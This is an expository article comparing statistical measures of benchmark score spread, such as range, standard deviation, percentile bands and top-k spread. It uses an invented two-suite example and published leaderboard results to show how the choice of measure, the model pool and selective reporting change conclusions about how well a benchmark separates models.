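# Score Spread as a Measure of How Well a Benchmark Separates AI Models

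## What the gap between the best and worst model is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that gives each AI model a score. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to rank models, choose between them and track progress over time. These uses depend on the benchmark giving different scores to models that really differ. As evidence that a benchmark does this, people often cite its score spread, which is how far apart the models' scores are. The simplest version is the highest score minus the lowest. It is easy to calculate from a published results table, which probably explains some of its popularity.

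### Scores, suites and pools

On many benchmarks the score is the percentage of items that a model gets right. The scoring rule can be more complicated, however, and it has a large effect on the spread. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents (models that write and run code on their own) 280 chains of twenty programming requests, with each request building on the code left by the previous one. The agents' first-attempt success rates on single requests run from 66.2% to 84.0%, a gap of 17.8 points. When the same agents' work is scored by whole chains, and a chain fails if even one hidden test still fails at the end, the success rates run from 38.2% to 66.8%, a gap of 28.6 points.

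An evaluation suite is a benchmark, or a group of benchmarks reported together, often with one averaged score. A current example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index as a weighted average of nine evaluations, ranging from 40 problems to 3,000 questions. One of the nine produces an Elo rating, like those chess federations compute from wins and losses. The firm converts this rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so two models 200 rating points apart score 0.1 apart. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, they would score 0.2 apart.

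The model pool is the set of models whose scores go into the calculation. A spread belongs to a benchmark and a pool together, and the same benchmark has a different spread for each set of models that someone runs on it. Given a pool, the range is

range = highest score in the pool − lowest score in the pool,

in percentage points where the scores are percentages. If the best model gets 80% and the worst 55%, the range is 25 points. Other statistics measure spread too, but the usual argument about benchmark quality starts from this one.

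### The claim

The gap between the best and worst models' scores is meant to show a benchmark's discrimination, which is its capacity to give reliably different scores to models that differ in the ability tested. The argument is that a wider gap means better discrimination.

Park and Kim (2026) make the argument in its usual form in *PRISM-VLM*, a benchmark for compact vision-language models, which are small or cheap systems that answer questions about images. Scores for 17 commercial models fell within a band of about 18 points on three older benchmarks, but spanned about 60 points on PRISM-VLM's composite score. Using the same models makes the comparison fair in that respect, but the choice of older benchmarks exaggerates the difference somewhat, since these three had some of the narrowest spreads available. Across Park and Kim's full pool of 42 models, the spread is 65 points on PRISM-VLM,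 compared with 33 for the average of all fifteen benchmarks from which they drew their items.

Other papers set a minimum for the gap. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) describes tests made from professional guidelines in teaching, diet and caregiving. For each practice in the guidelines, it measures discrimination as the difference in score between the strongest and weakest models. It treats a difference of about 20 points as the threshold for "meaningful separation" and anything above 50 as unusually strong. The median for the teaching practices was 71 points. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses the gap between the top and median models as a filter, and excludes four benchmarks from its analysis because their gap was below 0.05 on a normalized scale.

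Suite operators also remove benchmarks that no longer distinguish the leading models well enough. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave this reason for dropping IFBench, a test of instruction following, when it revised its index in June.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If models differ a lot in some ability and a test of that ability gives them all nearly the same score, the test has failed to register the difference. The definition of discrimination also requires two things that the range doesn't measure. The score differences must be reliable, so that a fresh set of similar items would give much the same result, and they must come from differences in the ability tested. Park and Kim accept the first condition. They write that a wider range "only matters if the gaps are statistically reliable", and their main evidence is a statistical test of every pair of models, with the range as a secondary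 result.

### What a narrow gap can mean

When a state-of-the-art model and a much smaller one get about the same score, the scores alone don't show whether the models have similar capabilities or the benchmark is unable to distinguish them. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise this question in *Benchmark²*.

A second test sometimes shows a difference between models that score alike on the first. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an older set of materials-science questions from a graduate entrance examination, but 36.7% and 55.4% on FrontierMat, whose 330 problems are about the outcomes of real research studies. This 18.7-point gap may overstate how far the two versions differ in materials science as a whole, because the researchers trained the better one further on the subject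 and used FrontierMat to guide that training. Even so, the true difference is unlikely to be as small as the 0.1 points on MaScQA.

MaScQA gives a narrow gap here most likely because of a ceiling effect, in which scores bunch together near the highest attainable score. If one model scores 95%, a better model can lead it by at most 5 points. A floor effect is the same bunching near the lowest score. In Qian and colleagues' results, the 7-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen2.5 leads the 1.5-billion-parameter version by 25.4 points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The lead shrinks to 8.1 points on the harder OlympiadBench because the smaller model solves nothing and the larger one solves very little. On multiple-choice tests, the floor is usually the guessing rate, which is 25% with four options.

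Both effects arise from individual items. An item that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, adds nothing to the distance between their scores. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) therefore treats an item's discriminating power as a function of the distance between its difficulty and the capability of the leading models. A large share of items can fail to separate the models even when the best score is well below the maximum. Six of the models that Chen and colleagues tested had identical scores on each of 153 problems out of 330, so all the differences between those six come from the other 177.

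Sometimes scores are close because the models really are alike. On the coding benchmark of Cuadron and Gupta, seven of the ten agents completed between 45.4% and 51.8% of the chains, and a statistical test separated only 2 of the 21 possible pairs among them. These scores are far from both the ceiling and the floor, and the same test put two agents ahead of all seven and one behind all seven, so the benchmark can detect moderate differences in this range. The seven are therefore probably close to each other at this kind of work, or at least closer than 280 chains can resolve. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use "stagnation" for cases where the top models are statistically alike but still short of the ceiling, and "saturation" only for cases where they are also near it. They leave the cause of stagnation open, since it may be the models, noise or a benchmark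 that is not sensitive enough.

Noise needs a measure of its own. The standard error of a score is the typical amount by which the score would vary if someone drew the items afresh from the same source. For a model that gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent items right, it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At 50% correct, the standard error is 1.6 points on 1,000 items and 5 points on 100. Two models a point or two apart on a test of 100 items may well rank in the opposite order on another 100. Noise can also produce a wide range when there are very few items. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a geochemistry simulator, reports the range of five models' scores on each of its scenarios. One scenario has a single item, which some models got right and others did not, so the range is 100 points. The paper rightly calls this range "mechanically maximal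 rather than informative".

### What a wide gap can mean

Even when a benchmark has many items, the range depends only on the best and worst models' scores. Qian and colleagues ran eleven models on ARC, a set of science questions, and the scores went from 56.7% to 95.0%, a range of 38.3 points. The lowest score came from a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing that model cuts the range by more than half, to 16.9 points. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, removing the same model also cuts the range by more than half, from 48.1 points to 23.0.

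The 60-point range that Park and Kim report for their 17 commercial models is also considerably wider because of one model, Claude Haiku 3, which scores 11.5 out of 100. The other 16 span 41 points. But Haiku 3 ranks last on each of the three older benchmarks in the comparison too, and without it their ranges shrink to between 10 and 14 points, so the new benchmark still has the widest range.

Even without such an outlier, a benchmark can have a wide range of scores and fail to separate its top models. Cuadron and Gupta reanalyzed the published results of SlopCodeBench, another benchmark for coding agents, on which 15 models score between 4.1% and 28.1% by one of its measures, a range of 24 points. Using the published counts, they found that no two of the top five models differ by more than chance could explain. Their own benchmark has a range of 28.6 points, yet the same statistical test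 separates six of the ten pairs among its top five. They have an obvious interest in this result, and they note that it holds only for the models each team chose to run. Still, it is evidence against using the range alone to measure how well a benchmark separates models.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Seven models, M1 to M7, take two suites of 1,000 items each. A model's score on each suite is the percentage of items it answers correctly.

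| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 | M7 | Range | Gap from M1 to M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | 97 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 70 | 40 | 57 | 3 |
| Suite B | 62 | 55 | 49 | 44 | 38 | 30 | 25 | 37 | 24 |

Suite A has the larger range, 57 points to 37, but someone choosing among the five strongest models would learn far more from suite B. The first and fifth models differ by 3 points on A (30 items in 1,000) and by 24 points on B (240 items in 1,000). The other 54 points of A's range lie between M5 and M7.

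A developer of small models might still reasonably prefer A, because it puts M6 and M7 30 points apart, while B puts them only 5 apart. A's figures don't show why its top five scores are so close. The five models may be nearly equal at what A tests, or A's items may be too easy for them. B's wider gaps suggest that A's items are too easy, but only if the two suites test the same ability.

Several questions have to be settled, in order, before judging whether suite A or suite B separates the models better. The first is which statistic to use, since the range is only one candidate, and the second is which models to include, since any statistic depends on the pool. One can then compare the spread with the measurement noise and count how many pairs of models each suite separates. The next question is whether scores are near the ceiling, which determines how to read the close scores at the top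 of suite A. The last is what causes the spread, since scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to the ability tested.

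## Choosing a measure of spread

In the worked example, suite A has the wider range and suite B has the wider gap among the five strongest models. Other common measures of spread also give conflicting rankings of the two suites. In the results below for seven measures, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ are the scores of *n* models from best to worst, and x̄ is their mean, which is 84.0 on suite A and 43.3 on suite B.

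| Measure | Calculation | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | x₁ − xₙ | 57 | 37 |
| Standard deviation | typical distance of a score from the mean | 20.0 | 12.3 |
| Mean absolute difference | average gap between two models, over all pairs | 21.4 | 16.4 |
| 10th-to-90th percentile band | 90th percentile − 10th percentile | 38.4 | 29.8 |
| Top-five spread | x₁ − x₅ | 3 | 24 |
| Relative dispersion | range / x̄ | 0.68 | 0.85 |
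| Coefficient of variation | standard deviation / x̄ | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Suite A does better on the first four measures and suite B on the last three. Anyone promoting either suite can therefore find a respectable statistic that favours it, which is a good reason to choose the measure before looking at the results.

### Measures that use the whole pool

The range depends on only two models, as the ARC results showed. Adding a model to the pool can widen the range but never narrow it, so large pools tend to have larger ranges than small ones.

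The standard deviation uses every score:

standard deviation = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / *n* ).

The formula squares the distances, so a model far from the others has a large influence on the result. On suite A, M7 lies 44 points below the mean and accounts for 69% of the sum of squares. Some software divides by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which gives 21.6 for suite A and 13.3 for suite B. With a pool this small, a paper should state which version it uses.

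The mean absolute difference is the average gap between two models:

mean absolute difference = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2), summed over all pairs.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) measure spread as the average difference in score between pairs of models. They call this the discriminability index, though statisticians know it as the Gini mean difference. They calculate it for ProofGrid, their set of 15 tasks about writing and checking logical proofs. In one task, 24 models looked for errors in 300 short proofs and scored between 0.23 and 0.94. The index for this task is 0.27, or 27 percentage points.

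Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe the index as lying between 0 and 1, but it can't get close to 1 with more than a few models. It is largest when half the models score 0 and half score 1, and even then the models within each half don't differ from each other. For 24 models the maximum is 0.52, so a value of 0.27 is about half the maximum and indicates more spread than the 0-to-1 scale suggests.

They also say that the index tends to be more robust to outliers than the standard deviation because it doesn't square anything. This advantage can disappear in a small pool. Removing M7 from suite A cuts the standard deviation from 20.0 to 9.6, the mean absolute difference from 21.4 to 9.5, and the range from 57 to 27, so all three fall by a little over half.

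None of these measures shows where in the ranking the differences lie. On suite A, the 11 pairs that include M6 or M7 account for 97% of the total difference, and the 10 pairs among the top five account for the other 3%. Scores also cluster at the top in the proof-checking task, where the top seven models score between 0.89 and 0.94 and differ by about 0.02 on average. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out this clustering but don't consider it a serious fault, because they think a test is useful as long as it separates weak, middling and strong models. That seems right for a general test, but a test that does only this is little help to someone choosing among the top seven.

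### Measures that leave some models out

A measure of spread can limit the influence of extreme models by ignoring both ends of the ranking. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in an audit of 158 benchmarks, using scores from developers' technical reports. It subtracts the 10th percentile of the scores from the 90th and divides by 100, the top of the scale. It calls the result a "robust coefficient of variation", which is misleading because a coefficient of variation divides by the mean. Among the benchmarks shown in detail, the values run from 0.12 for HumanEval, an older coding test, to 0.64 for the telecom part of Tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The middle 80% of models therefore span about 12 points on HumanEval and 64 on the telecom test, although the two sets of models differ.

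The percentile band works well if the pool is large enough. The 11 models that Qian and colleagues ran on ARC have a range of 38.3 points, much of it due to one weak model, but their band is only 16.1 points. With only seven models, the 10th percentile falls between the worst score and the second worst. On suite A, linear interpolation puts it at 58, so M7 still lowers it a lot. Nearest rank, another common convention, uses the worst score, which makes the band equal to the range. Zhu and colleagues accept benchmarks with as few as three models, and at that size linear interpolation makes the band exactly 0.8 times the range, whatever the middle model scores.

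Zhu and colleagues tried six percentile intervals, from the full range to the middle half, and found that their ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. The rank correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.992, where 1 means an identical order. This is weaker support than it sounds because the ranking comes from their whole health index, which combines the interval with a count of separated pairs, the remaining headroom and how widely developers use the benchmark. A benchmark's interval could therefore change considerably without moving it far in the ranking.

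The top-*k* spread, x₁ − xₖ, is the natural measure for a reader who cares about the leading models. Akhtar and colleagues set *k* at 5, arguing that a smaller *k* gives unstable estimates and a larger one mixes leading models with older ones. Most benchmarks in their data also have scores for only about five to seven recent, highly capable models. Changing *k* from 5 to 3 left the order of their 60 benchmarks much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 48% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories.

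In the worked example, the spread among the top three models is 1 point on suite A and 13 on suite B. At *k* = 6 the spreads are 27 and 32, and suite A's becomes the larger only when M7 is included at *k* = 7. Reporting several values of *k* reveals this reversal. The *PRISM-VLM* paper reports several, and its benchmark's range exceeds the average range of the older benchmarks at every *k*. For the top five commercial models, the range is 131% wider than that average, a larger margin than for the full pool. This is good evidence that weak models alone do not produce the extra width.

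*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* uses the gap between the best and median models as its filter, a measure related to the top-*k* spread. The gap is 0.02 of the possible score range for suite A and 0.18 for suite B. The median is a reasonable comparison point if the pool is balanced, but adding weak models lowers it and inflates the gap.

### The upper-lower index

Educational testers had a similar problem long before anyone tested language models. They wanted to know whether a question separated strong students from weak ones, and a comparison of one strong student with one weak student would have been mostly luck. So they compared groups. For each question, the upper-lower index is

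D = *p*_H − *p*_L,

where *p*_H is the proportion of the highest-scoring group that answered correctly, and *p*_L the same proportion for the lowest-scoring group. If 80% of the high group and 35% of the low group get a question right, D is 0.45. Fan (1952), in *Note on Construction of an Item Analysis Table*, built a table for converting the two proportions into measures of a question's difficulty and discrimination.

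Each group conventionally contains 27% of the students, a rule that goes back to the psychologist Truman Kelley. Larger groups give steadier averages, but they include more students with middling scores, so the two groups differ less. Suppose total scores follow a normal distribution, each group contains a fraction *q* of the students, and answers to the question vary about equally within both groups. The difference between the groups, relative to its standard error, is then proportional to φ(*z*)/√*q*, where *z* is the score that cuts off the top fraction *q* and φ is the height of the normal curve there. This quantity is 0.55 at 10%, 0.64 at 27% and 0.56 at 50%. It peaks at 27%, but anything between 20% and 33% is nearly as good.

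*Learning More from Less* (2026), a paper on shortening benchmarks, applies the index to models. It ranks them by overall score, puts the top 27% in a high group and the bottom 27% in a low group (rounded down, but at least one model in each), and calculates D for every item. The average of D over all items equals the mean score of the high group minus the mean score of the low group, so it measures spread for the whole benchmark.

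With seven models, though, 27% rounds down to one model per group, and the average of D is again the range. Two models per group would give 41.5 points for suite A and 31.0 for suite B. A pool of 42 models, like the one in *PRISM-VLM*, would have 11 in each group, so a single odd model would have fairly little effect. The 27% figure isn't strongly justified for models, because the argument for it assumes a normal distribution, and leaderboard scores rarely look normally distributed.

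### Dividing by the mean

All the measures so far are in the units of the score. This is awkward if one benchmark reports accuracy and another reports perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text that has no upper limit. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, therefore divide the range by the mean score of the pool:

relative dispersion = (x₁ − xₙ) / x̄.

Relative dispersion was chosen from more than twenty candidates because, when divided by a measure of noise, it best predicted whether rankings of small models would hold for larger ones. The goal was a measure that is high when scores are both widely and evenly spread. But the formula uses only the best, worst and mean scores, so it doesn't measure evenness. Any seven scores with the same best, worst and mean as suite A's would also have a relative dispersion of 0.68.

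The standard deviation divided by the mean is the coefficient of variation. The mean absolute difference divided by twice the mean is approximately the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Both have the main problem of relative dispersion, which is that they depend on how hard the test is. A range of 20 points gives a relative dispersion of 0.25 if the mean score is 80, and 1.0 if the mean is 20. Suite B overtakes suite A on these measures because its items are harder.

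Going from 5% to 10% correct doubles a model's success rate but cuts its error rate by only about 5%. Going from 85% to 90% raises the success rate by only 6% but cuts the error rate by a third. Whether it is more natural to compare success rates or error rates depends on how the model is used. Someone relying on a model to process invoices, for example, probably cares more about the errors.

Relative dispersion depends heavily on whether models are scored by accuracy or by error rate. Suppose a pool's accuracies run from 90% to 98% with a mean of 94%. The relative dispersion is 8/94, or about 0.09. The same models have error rates from 2% to 10% with a mean of 6%, which gives a relative dispersion of 8/6, or about 1.33. In the worked example, switching to error rates raises suite A's relative dispersion from 0.68 to 3.56 and lowers suite B's from 0.85 to 0.65, which reverses their order.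 The switch does not change the range, the standard deviation or the mean absolute difference.

Dividing the spread by the mean removes the effect of a change of unit only if zero stays in the same place. Two models with Elo ratings of 1,300 and 1,500 have a relative dispersion of 0.14. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from Elo ratings before rescaling them, which turns these ratings into 0.4 and 0.5 and raises the relative dispersion to 0.22.

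Guessing causes a similar difficulty on multiple-choice tests. *Cetvel* (2025), a collection of Turkish language tasks, uses the Gini coefficient to judge which types of task best differentiate models. The coefficient is 0.490 for grammar correction and 0.402 for machine translation, but only 0.090 for multiple-choice questions and 0.039 for language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Some of this contrast is probably real, but average scores also differ widely between tasks. On translation, all but one of the models built for Turkish score 3.1 or less out of 100, which lowers the mean. On XCOPA, a multiple-choice test with two options, guessing gives about 50%. A model with half a billion parameters scores 53.6% there and the best model scores 68.0%, which is 1.3 times as high but 5 times as far above the guessing rate.

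### The Discriminability Score

Qian and colleagues combine a coefficient of variation with a count of pairs. Their Discriminability Score is

DS = (standard deviation / mean) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart).

The 2-point margin is fixed, regardless of the number of items. On suite A, 12 of the 21 pairs differ by more than 2 points, so the score is 0.239 × √(12/21), or 0.18. On suite B, all 21 pairs do, and the score is 0.28.

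Qian and colleagues calculated the score for 11 models on 15 benchmarks, and their results include a striking reversal. ARC's scores run from 56% to 95% and its Discriminability Score is 0.11. On IFBench, the instruction-following test, scores run only from 11% to 32%, yet its Discriminability Score is 0.31. They publish every model's score, so one can retrace the calculation and try other measures:

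| | ARC | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 86.8 | 23.4 |
| Standard deviation | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| Pairs more than 2 points apart | 80% | 85% |
| Discriminability Score | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Discriminability Score from error rates | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 10th-to-90th percentile band | 16.1 | 19.3 |
| Top-five spread | 1.8 | 7.1 |

The share of separated pairs is similar on both benchmarks, and ARC has the larger standard deviation. The Discriminability Score ranks IFBench higher almost entirely because of the mean, and calculating the score from error rates puts ARC ahead. Even so, the score's original ranking seems plausible, though partly for the wrong reason. IFBench may well be the better test for separating most of these models, because its percentile band and top-five spread, which don't involve the mean, are both wider than ARC's.

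Comparing IFBench with SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, shows the effect of the mean more clearly, because no model is near the ceiling on either test. SIQA's standard deviation is 8.2 points, slightly larger than IFBench's. But SIQA's mean score is 45.5%, and its Discriminability Score is only 0.17.

The scores are also quite uncertain. Qian and colleagues estimated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data. The interval is 0.06 to 0.51 for ARC and 0.23 to 0.39 for IFBench. They attribute the variability to the score being sensitive to which models are in the pool.

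### Published cut-offs

Several papers set a minimum value that a measure must reach for a benchmark to count as good. These thresholds are conventions, and the papers give little support for them.

Qian and colleagues write that they "empirically find" good differentiation above 0.4 and minimal discrimination below 0.2, and they recommend 0.2 as a minimum for new benchmarks. They don't describe an independent test of good differentiation that would favour these thresholds over, say, 0.3 and 0.1. ARC's confidence interval extends from below 0.2 to above 0.4. The three benchmarks with the highest values, all above 0.7, are sets of difficult mathematics problems on which at least one model scores zero, so a low mean score contributes to their high values.

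Arkoudas and Batzoglou divide their index into bands. A benchmark is strongly saturated below 0.05, shows early signs of compression from 0.05 to 0.10, has healthy discrimination from 0.10 to 0.20, and has strong discrimination above 0.20. They present the bands as practical guidelines based on the values that occur in realistic evaluations. The bands therefore show whether a value is high or low compared with other benchmarks, but not how large a difference someone choosing a model would need.

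*Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* bases its thresholds on an analogy with school grades. It argues that a student who scores 50 out of 100 clearly differs from one who scores 100, so a gap of 0.50 between the best and worst models on a group of items is strong. The methods section applies 0.50 to gaps between models and 0.20 to gaps between levels of cognitive difficulty, but the results section uses 0.20 for models too. However, the paper warns that gaps between models are not directly comparable to gaps between students.

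The paper's results also show how easily a pool of models can pass such a threshold. Six of the eight models average between 67.0% and 73.2% on the teaching questions, and the other two average 36.3% and 20.6%. Those two could produce a large gap between best and worst on almost every teaching practice, even if the questions hardly separated the other six. By the paper's criteria, 35 of the 36 practices separate models strongly.

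The published cut-offs contradict each other when applied to the worked example. Suite A's mean absolute difference of 0.21 is strong discrimination under Arkoudas and Batzoglou's bands, but its Discriminability Score of 0.18 is minimal under Qian and colleagues' bands. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* would exclude suite A as saturated, because the gap between its best and median models is 0.02, below the paper's threshold of 0.05. Suite B would pass that filter, and the other two schemes would place it in their middle categories.

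A sensible default is to report the mean absolute difference and the top-*k* spread for a few values of *k*, both in percentage points, alongside the mean score. The mean absolute difference covers all the models, and the top-*k* spread shows whether the best ones differ. If the scores have no common unit and must be divided by the mean, the report should state whether the figures are for success or error, and whether switching between the two changes the order of the benchmarks.

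## Choosing the models to include

Whether suite A or suite B has the wider range of scores depends on two models, M6 and M7. Leaving them out reduces A's range from 57 points to 3 and B's from 37 to 24, even though the test items are the same. A range is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models were included, how many there were, and whether their scores come from comparable tests.

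### The number of models

Larger pools tend to have wider ranges, and in one simple case it is easy to calculate by how much. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

expected range = d₂ × σ,

where d₂ depends only on the number of models. Factories use the same relation to monitor variation in small samples of their products, so tables of d₂ are easy to find. Quality America's *control chart constants* gives 2.326 for a sample of 5, 3.078 for 10 and 3.735 for 20. On a benchmark where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, one would expect a range of about 23 points from 5 models and 37 points from 20.

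Dividing a published range by d₂ gives an estimate of the standard deviation, which can be used to roughly compare pools of different sizes. A range of 30 points from 5 models implies a standard deviation of about 13, while a range of 37 points from 20 models implies only about 10. SAS's *D2 Function* notes that, as the sample grows, this estimate becomes less efficient relative to a standard deviation calculated from all the scores. It is mainly useful when a paper gives the range and the number of models but not the scores. The estimate also assumes that the scores are normally distributed, and a single very weak model can make it inaccurate by violating that assumption.

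Ranges also vary more from sample to sample when the pool is small. By the same table, the range of 20 normally distributed scores typically varies by about 20% of its expected value, compared with 37% for 5 scores and 52% for 3. When many benchmarks are ranked by spread, those with few scores will therefore tend to collect at both ends of the list. This is a reason for caution about the benchmark audit by Zhu and colleagues. In their data, SWE-Lancer, a test of paid software work, has a usage count of 3 and a discrimination score of 0.998. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, has a usage count of 56 and a discrimination score of 0.661. SWE-Lancer may really be better at separating models, but there are too few results to establish that.

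### One leaderboard, two orders

The *PRISM-VLM* leaderboard shows how much the choice of pool can affect score spread on real benchmarks. Park and Kim chose 42 compact models released between March 2024 and April 2026, favouring a variety of developers over a larger number of models. Of these, 25 have open weights and at most 10 billion parameters, and 17 are cheap commercial models. The leaderboard covers five older benchmarks: ScienceQA (school science), AI2D (diagrams), Mantis (questions about several images at once), GQA (the contents of photographs) and OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge). The first two columns below give the range for each pool. The last two are recalculated from the published scores of the commercial models. All figures are in percentage points.

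| Benchmark | Range, all 42 models | Range, 17 commercial models | Range, commercial without Claude Haiku 3 | Mean absolute difference, 17 commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 38.1 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 8.2 |
| AI2D | 34.8 | 27.5 | 26.4 | 9.8 |
| Mantis | 30.5 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 6.6 |
| GQA | 25.2 | 20.4 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| OK-VQA | 24.2 | 17.1 | 10.1 | 5.1 |

Across all 42 models, the benchmarks in order from widest to narrowest score spread are ScienceQA, AI2D, Mantis, GQA and OK-VQA. When only the commercial models are included, ScienceQA and AI2D swap places and Mantis drops from third to last.

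Pool size explains only part of this. If scores are normally distributed, the range for 42 models should be about a fifth wider than the range for 17. The GQA and AI2D ranges are about a quarter wider in the full pool, which is close to that, but the Mantis range nearly doubles. Almost all the extra width on Mantis is at the bottom, where the worst commercial model scores 35.1% and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, an open model with one billion parameters, scores 21.7%. At the top, the best open model leads the best commercial one by only 1.5 points. Mantis therefore separates very small models from the rest, which doesn't help someone choose among commercial models.

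Mantis's last place among the five benchmarks for commercial models depends on Claude Haiku 3, so it doesn't show that Mantis is the worst of the five for those models. Haiku 3 is also the outlier that widens the range of PRISM-VLM's own score. It is far behind the others on GQA and OK-VQA but only slightly behind on Mantis, and without it Mantis returns to third place. Removing any one of the other 16 models leaves the order of the five benchmarks unchanged. The mean absolute difference puts Mantis third even with Haiku 3 included. The change at the top is more robust, since AI2D stays ahead of ScienceQA among commercial models on both measures. Mantis also has only 205 items, the fewest of the five, so measurement noise may account for some of its score differences.

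### Pools matched by training compute

One way to make a pool more meaningful is to include only models that had similar resources. Heineman and colleagues did this with openly available base models, meaning models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They formed four pools around the four sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open models. Each pool contains models trained with within 10% of the same estimated number of arithmetic operations, and each has at least eight members. The largest-scale pool used about 60 times as much computation per model as the smallest. On two of the benchmarks, relative dispersion (the range divided by the mean score) was as follows:

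| OLMo 2 model that defines the pool | HellaSwag | Minerva MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.180 | 0.568 |
| 7 billion | 0.061 | 0.643 |
| 13 billion | 0.054 | 0.567 |
| 32 billion | 0.028 | 0.409 |

HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible ending for a short description, and Minerva MATH consists of competition mathematics problems. As scale increases, the dispersion on HellaSwag falls by more than a factor of six. On Minerva MATH it rises and then falls, and at the largest scale it is still about 15 times as high as on HellaSwag.

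Matching models by compute helps because compute has a large effect on scores. In a pool that mixes all four scales, almost any benchmark on which bigger models do better will have a wide range of scores. That range mostly confirms what the developer already knows, that using 60 times as much compute produces a better model. The developer has to choose training data and methods for a given amount of compute, and a matched pool shows whether the benchmark separates models that differ in these ways. HellaSwag would seem to separate models well in a mixed pool, but it barely separates those at the largest scale.

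Heineman and colleagues also matched models more strictly in some of their experiments. At each of several small sizes, they compared 25 models that differed in their training corpus, which is the choice a developer would be trying to make. Few people can train 25 models for such a comparison, however. Commercial developers rarely disclose their training compute, but their models can be matched by price or release date instead.

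Relative dispersion depends on the mean score, which rises with scale, so a fall in relative dispersion doesn't always mean that the range in points narrowed. On HellaSwag the range must have narrowed, because with a constant range, a sixfold fall would require a mean score below 16% in the smallest pool, and guessing alone gives 25%. On Minerva MATH, relative dispersion fell from 0.643 to 0.409, but the range in points actually grew if the mean score rose by more than 57% between those two scales, which is quite possible on hard mathematics problems. The four pools also contain different models, which may account for some of the changes.

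### Missing and selectively reported scores

Many comparisons use scores from published tables, which don't include a score for every model on every benchmark. The gaps are often not random. *GardenBench* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that developers report new models' results on benchmarks where the models do well and don't disclose weaker results.

Even a few missing scores can reverse a comparison. Suppose the developers of M6 and M7 publish only their results on suite A, because their scores of 70 and 40 there look better than their 30 and 25 on suite B. Suite A then has a range of 57 points across seven models, and suite B has a range of 24 points across five, although B has by far the wider range across the five models with scores on both. Missing scores can also narrow a range, if a developer withholds what would have been the lowest score.

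It is unclear how common this is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a common scale of capability, tested for strategic reporting and found no statistically significant evidence of it. That counts against a large, uniform effect, but the test could easily have missed a smaller one. The paper also found that its estimates depended on which benchmarks it included, so gaps in the data can affect them even when no one reports strategically.

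Another problem is that one name in a results table can cover several models. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and this version differed substantially from the one Meta released. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If so, the Llama 4 row in a table covers more than one model, and two benchmarks compared over "the same models" may have been run on different ones.

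Developers may also test several variants privately and publish the best. The best of *n* normally distributed scores lies on average d₂/2 standard deviations above the mean, where d₂ is the constant for the expected range. If five independent variants have scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will on average be about 2.3 points above their mean. Variants of one model usually resemble each other, which would make the gain smaller. An advantage of this size hardly affects a range of 60 points, but it could account for most of a 3-point gap among the leaders. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines whether hidden selection could have produced published leads under stated assumptions, but does not show whether any developer actually did it.

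### Prompts and reasoning effort

Scores in the same table may come from tests run under different conditions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research showing that developers frequently use nonstandard prompts, and that third-party tests often produce substantially lower scores. If a pool mixes both kinds of score, the gaps between models can partly reflect differences in how the models were tested. If a third party's prompt lowers M5's score by 3 points on suite A, the spread among the top five grows from 3 points to 6. The same drop on suite B would widen the spread only from 24 points to 27. This distortion is greatest for benchmarks with close scores, which are usually the ones whose spread is in dispute.

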